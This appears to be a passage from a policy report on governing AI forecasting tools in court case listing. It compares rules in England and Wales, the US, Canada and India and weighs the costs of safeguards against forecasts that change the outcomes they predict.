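In England and Wales, listing is a judicial function. The Constitutional Reform Act 2005 makes the Lady Chief Justice responsible for how courts allocate work, as the Judiciary of England and Wales notes in its response to Leveson. But the courts service, an agency of the Ministry of Justice, is developing the listing tools, so judges are responsible for lists that the ministry's software helps to make.

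This division could leave nobody looking for feedback. A Resident Judge can reject a suggested slot but sees the results of only one court centre. The ministry can compare courts and change the model, but it doesn't decide which cases come first. The Criminal Courts Improvement Group, which the Senior Presiding Judge chairs, brings the judiciary and the ministry together. It has agreed that AI needs strong guardrails, transparency requirements and strict data rules, but its published summary does not mention checking whether a tool changes the outcomes it forecasts.

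The UK's public register of algorithms could make some of this visible. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, government departments and many of their agencies must publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The record describes how the tool works, its data and risks, who is responsible for it, how people oversee it and how someone can seek a review. This requirement is government policy, not a statutory duty. It doesn't require departments to test the tool, so a department could complete the record truthfully without measuring the tool's effects.

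*Response from Temitope Lawal and Marion Oswald*, a submission to Leveson's review, recommends a duty to disclose where AI has enabled key steps in criminal procedure, and independent oversight by bodies such as data ethics committees. It also warns against treating speed as the main measure of success. In one police pilot, software that transcribed interviews helped officers produce witness statements faster, but its errors and the corrections gave prosecutors more material to review. An evaluation that counted only police time would have missed this extra work, and an evaluation of listing software could similarly miss work the software creates for lawyers.

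### American and Canadian rules for agencies

The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) applies to federal agencies. It treats AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights or access to government services. Agencies must test such systems before launch, assess their impact, monitor them afterwards, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing.

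Whether scheduling counts under the memorandum depends on how one describes the decision. The Social Security Administration's score largely determines which disability claims are fast-tracked, but an examiner decides whether to allow them. The agency could argue that the score affects only speed. A seriously ill claimant who waits seven months instead of two weeks might argue that the delay is itself a significant effect. The memorandum also applies to immigration courts, because they belong to the Justice Department.

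The monitoring duty covers both performance and adverse impacts. A self-fulfilling forecast can appear to perform better each year, so an agency would have to examine the forecast's impacts to find the problem.

The memorandum does not bind the federal judiciary or state courts, which make their own rules. In interim guidance issued in 2025, the federal courts' administrative office cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI, which leaves open whether scheduling is one. Some court rules apply only to generative AI, which produces text or images. California's rule 10.430, for example, requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy on it. A statistical model that forecasts hearing lengths would fall outside that rule, even if it affected far more cases than a drafting tool.

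MacKenzie argues that judges can no longer excuse themselves by saying they did not choose the software. He suggests they ask which tool produced an output, how it entered the report before them, whether anyone has validated its method, and whether the defendant has had a chance to challenge it. These questions are easier to ask about a risk score in a bail report than about a calendar, where the forecast may appear only as a short gap between two hearings.

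Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to software that federal departments use to make or support administrative decisions about clients. It requires departments to monitor outcomes for unintended results. The immigration department has published an impact assessment under the directive for a system that sorts visitor-visa applications by complexity, which is much like assigning cases to tracks. The directive might not cover software that only chooses a hearing date, and it does not govern judges' decisions.

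### India's announcement and its draft rules

The most ambitious plan is in India. In March 2026, Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court to deploy AI to end human role in case listing* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chief Justice Surya Kant had decided to let AI take over case listing and bench allocation. Bench allocation means choosing which judges hear a case, a power the chief justice holds as "master of the roster".

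The immediate cause was a petition against a state law on gangs, according to The Statesman's *Why the Supreme Court now wants AI to handle case listing*. The petition came before the chief justice's bench even though another bench had dismissed a very similar challenge in 2022. An internal review also reportedly found that some officials had stayed in the same posts too long and that old technology had allowed irregular case allocation. The article describes no safeguards for the new software. A search for similar earlier cases could have caught that particular lapse without a forecast.

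The Supreme Court of India published draft regulations in June and reissued them with its *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026). They classify listing as an administrative function and permit AI for scheduling hearings and prioritising dockets, subject to written approval and supervision by named officers. If the court adopts them, it could not go as far as the March report suggested and remove people entirely, but it could come close, because staff would not have to verify each output of an administrative tool that the court's AI Secretariat has certified as reliable.

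The draft treats the five kinds of scheduling forecast very differently:

| Forecast | Likely position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Hearing length | Allowed |
| Whether a hearing will go ahead | Unclear, and probably banned if it predicts what parties, lawyers or witnesses will do |
| Non-attendance | Banned |
| Time to resolution | Allowed |
| Likely result | Barred, though perhaps not permanently |

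The ban on forecasting non-attendance would prevent a court from double-booking people whom software rates as unreliable. It would also stop the court from using such scores to decide who gets an extra reminder, though the court could remind everyone. The bar on predicting results is weaker. Mishra, Narain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence* that it is not on the list of absolute prohibitions, so a chief justice might be able to relax it.

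That leaves hearing-length forecasts, and the draft's checks are poorly suited to detecting feedback from them. The draft allows courts to test a system in a controlled environment first, but forbids them to use its outputs in any real decision during the test. This is silent running, which cannot show how a forecast changes a hearing. The required impact assessment covers bias, errors, security and explanations, but not whether the software changes the outcomes it predicts.

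After launch, the court must audit every system at least once a year. Auditors who checked only accuracy could mistake feedback for progress. In the earlier example of a court that kept retraining its delay forecast, they would have seen the error shrink with each retraining while cases took longer. The audits must also be in-house, and the court may not share code or data with outsiders for an audit elsewhere. Mishra and colleagues object that the same institutions would develop, approve and audit the tools.

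Under one clause in the draft, contracts with private suppliers must forbid them to retrain a model on court data without written approval from a committee of judges. The committee could withhold approval until the supplier showed how the previous model affected hearings, though the drafters may not have intended this use. The draft does not tell the committee to ask for this evidence, and the clause does not cover models that courts build themselves.

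Parties must be told when AI materially assists with case management that may affect their proceedings. But the draft's own complaints procedure covers only harm from prohibited uses. A tenant who lost because an approved tool suggested too short a hearing slot would have to rely on other legal remedies.

In August, the chief justice said at a hearing that the judiciary's use of AI was already well regulated, LiveLaw (2026) reported. The regulations were still a draft in late November, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, which represents lawyers who file cases there, questions whether the court has the power to bind India's High Courts through these regulations, LiveLaw reported.

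### Is choosing a date only administration?

People who want fast adoption start with the harm that court delays already cause. Writers in ThePrint point out that litigants who have lost a day's wages waiting for a hearing that never happened cannot take their case to a different court. They welcome the Indian plan because an algorithm with an audit trail would show who allocated a case and why. In Supreme Court Observer's *The Master and the machine* (2026), the lawyer Mahfooz Nazki argues that software already helps with listing, and that AI would only improve the order of cases without changing the chief justice's authority.

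Leaving case assignment to human discretion also causes problems. In 2018, four Supreme Court judges publicly complained about how the court assigned important cases. *Supreme Court Needs Proper Roster Ruling Out Manual Intervention Of CJI* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that the retired judge Abhay Oka said in October that the court needed a roster in which the chief justice could not intervene manually. The issue arose again in November, when two cases were moved from one judge's bench (Hindustan Times, *Two cases moved from judge's bench*, 2026). Eklavya Dwivedi, another Supreme Court lawyer, foresees no danger in using AI for listing and said it would at least scrutinise every case in the same way (Supreme Court Observer, *Order in the Digital Court*, 2026).

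The opposing view is that a hearing date is part of the justice a person receives. Malak Bhatt, also a lawyer at the court, told Supreme Court Observer that software could delay the cases of vulnerable people whose first filings lack detailed documents. Bhatt thinks the biggest risk is that nobody will be accountable for the choice. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R want pilots, independent impact assessments and public consultation before courts adopt AI. They object to the draft's presumption in favour of adoption, which requires a court to give written reasons for refusing AI but not for using it. Mishra and colleagues say the judiciary has published no evaluation of the AI tools it already uses for translation and legal research.

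The evidence on patents and overdue motions supports the second side on one point, that the time available for a decision can change the decision. Scheduling can therefore do harm even if it is called "administrative". But this also applies to lists that people make by hand, which courts hardly ever evaluate. If judges should have to publish evidence about the effects of software, there seems to be little reason to exempt the present system.

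Much of the Indian dispute is about which judge hears a case, and assigning judges may not need AI. A court could draw lots among the qualified judges, as Italian courts do. This would prevent officials from steering a case to a particular judge, and it would avoid feedback because it uses no forecast. Deciding how much time a case needs requires a forecast, but according to an article in ThePrint, good data and fairly simple mathematics would be enough to start with.

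Evaluation doesn't have to delay adoption much either. Suppose a country has 100 courthouses and enough trainers to introduce the software in about eight each month, so the rollout will take about a year with or without a trial. If the court service chooses the order at random, the rollout also serves as a trial and takes no longer. Requiring a full study before the first courthouse starts would delay adoption much more, and every court would go without any benefit in the meantime.

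### What a listing officer can notice

Most of these rules rely on a person to check the software's suggestions, and that person can catch many errors in individual cases. For example, a listing officer may know that the tenant's surveyor can attend only in the morning, or that a case needs an interpreter the software left out.

Feedback is much harder to notice one case at a time. In the housing court, 50% of damp disputes finish at the first hearing in full slots and 30% in half-hour slots. An officer who follows ten of the shorter hearings might see three finish. If the true rate were still 50%, three or fewer would finish about 17% of the time, so the officer would have little reason for alarm. At that rate, the chance of 30 or fewer finishing in 100 hearings is only about 1 in 25,000. The drop is therefore clear in the court's totals, provided someone remembers how many disputes finished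 at the first hearing when the slots were longer.

Small effects are even harder to see. If forecasts shorten 100,000 hearings by two minutes each, nobody in a courtroom will notice, but together the parties lose more than 3,300 hours of hearing time, nearly as much as three judges provide in a year.

Experience can also mislead an officer who tries to learn from it, because neither accepting nor overriding a forecast shows how much time the dispute needed. If the officer accepts a forecast of 30 minutes and the hearing takes 30, the software seems right. If the officer overrides it and allows an hour, people may use the hour, and the officer seems right.

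Mishra and colleagues expect human reviewers to accept the software's output by default, so that their review mainly lends it legitimacy. Lawal and Oswald warn that court staff may lack the skills or time to check it. Training and lighter workloads could help with both problems, but even a well-trained officer with plenty of time would need figures from many cases to detect feedback. MacKenzie describes the same limit for judges, who "see the schedule, not the assumptions driving it".

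### Four safeguards and their costs

The main practical proposals are a standing holdout, published override rates, a named person who can suspend the tool, and a way for parties to contest a slot. The estimates below of what these would require assume a hypothetical court with 10,000 hearings a year, where each judge works 1,200 hours a year.

| Safeguard | Assumption | Cost in a year |
|---|---|---|
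| Standing holdout | 1,000 hearings waste ten minutes each | 167 judge hours |
| Published override rates | Staff spend two minutes recording the reason for each of 1,000 overrides | 33 staff hours |
| Power to suspend | One suspension of three months adds five minutes of staff work per hearing | 208 staff hours |
| Route to contest a slot | Judges spend ten minutes on each of 500 requests and grant 300 of them an extra half-hour | 233 judge hours |

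The holdout is the only one of the four that directly measures the forecast's effect, and in this example it takes about a seventh of one judge's time. It measures the effect less precisely for particular kinds of case. If 100 of the 1,000 hearings are damp disputes, the margin of error on the share that finish is about ten percentage points either way. The court can detect a fall from 50% to 30%, but a fall of five points could go unnoticed for years. Cases inside and outside the holdout compete for the same judges, so the court would also need to compare whole courthouses.

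Override rates are easy to collect but ambiguous. If officers change only 2% of the suggested slots, the software may be very good or the officers may have stopped checking. The rates are more useful when broken down by type of case. If officers override 30% of the forecasts for damp disputes and 3% of those for rent disputes, someone should ask them what the damp forecasts are missing. Publishing the rates could also change them, because managers might press officers with high rates to follow the software more often.

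Somebody must also have the power to suspend the tool. The Indian draft allows supervising officers to reject any output, which is different from switching off the model across a whole court. The draft does require a tested plan for returning to manual work. Any power to suspend the tool would need such a plan, because staff who have not made a list by hand for five years may do it badly. A suspension also would not change the dates already given or the habits that lawyers have formed.

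The person with the power to suspend the forecasts will rarely see a reason to use it if the tool is accurate and popular, so the court should set a trigger in advance. For instance, it could stop using the forecasts for any type of case where the share finishing at the first hearing is at least ten percentage points lower than the share among similar cases in the holdout. The power to suspend is therefore much more useful to a court that has a holdout.

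A way to contest a slot is the only one of the four that helps the person affected before the hearing. Bhatt proposes letting litigants ask a designated authority for an urgent date and receive recorded reasons for the decision. The court may recover some of the time this takes, because an extra half-hour now can prevent a second hearing later. If the court counts requests by type of case, it may also find that most come from damp disputes.

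The disadvantage is that people with lawyers will use the route more. A landlord's law firm will know that half an hour is short for a dispute with an expert witness, but a tenant without a lawyer probably won't. Any extra time also comes from other people in the queue. Nazki warns that lawyers may learn which keywords influence the software and draft their petitions to suit it. Dwivedi suggests making parties pay costs for inaccurate pleadings.

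*Supreme Court Justice Joymalya Bagchi bats for dedicated AI courts* (Roy, 2026) reports that Bagchi proposed in November that AI should take over routine work, including applications for early hearings. This would free judges' time. But if the same forecasts determined both the original date and whether a request for an earlier one succeeded, the request would no longer be an independent check.

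Parties can contest a forecast only if they know about it, but telling them can strengthen the feedback. A lawyer who learns that the software forecasts a thirty-minute hearing may decide not to call the surveyor instead of asking for more time. The court could reduce this risk by asking lawyers for their own estimates before disclosing the forecast. This would also give the court a record of what they estimated before the software could influence them.
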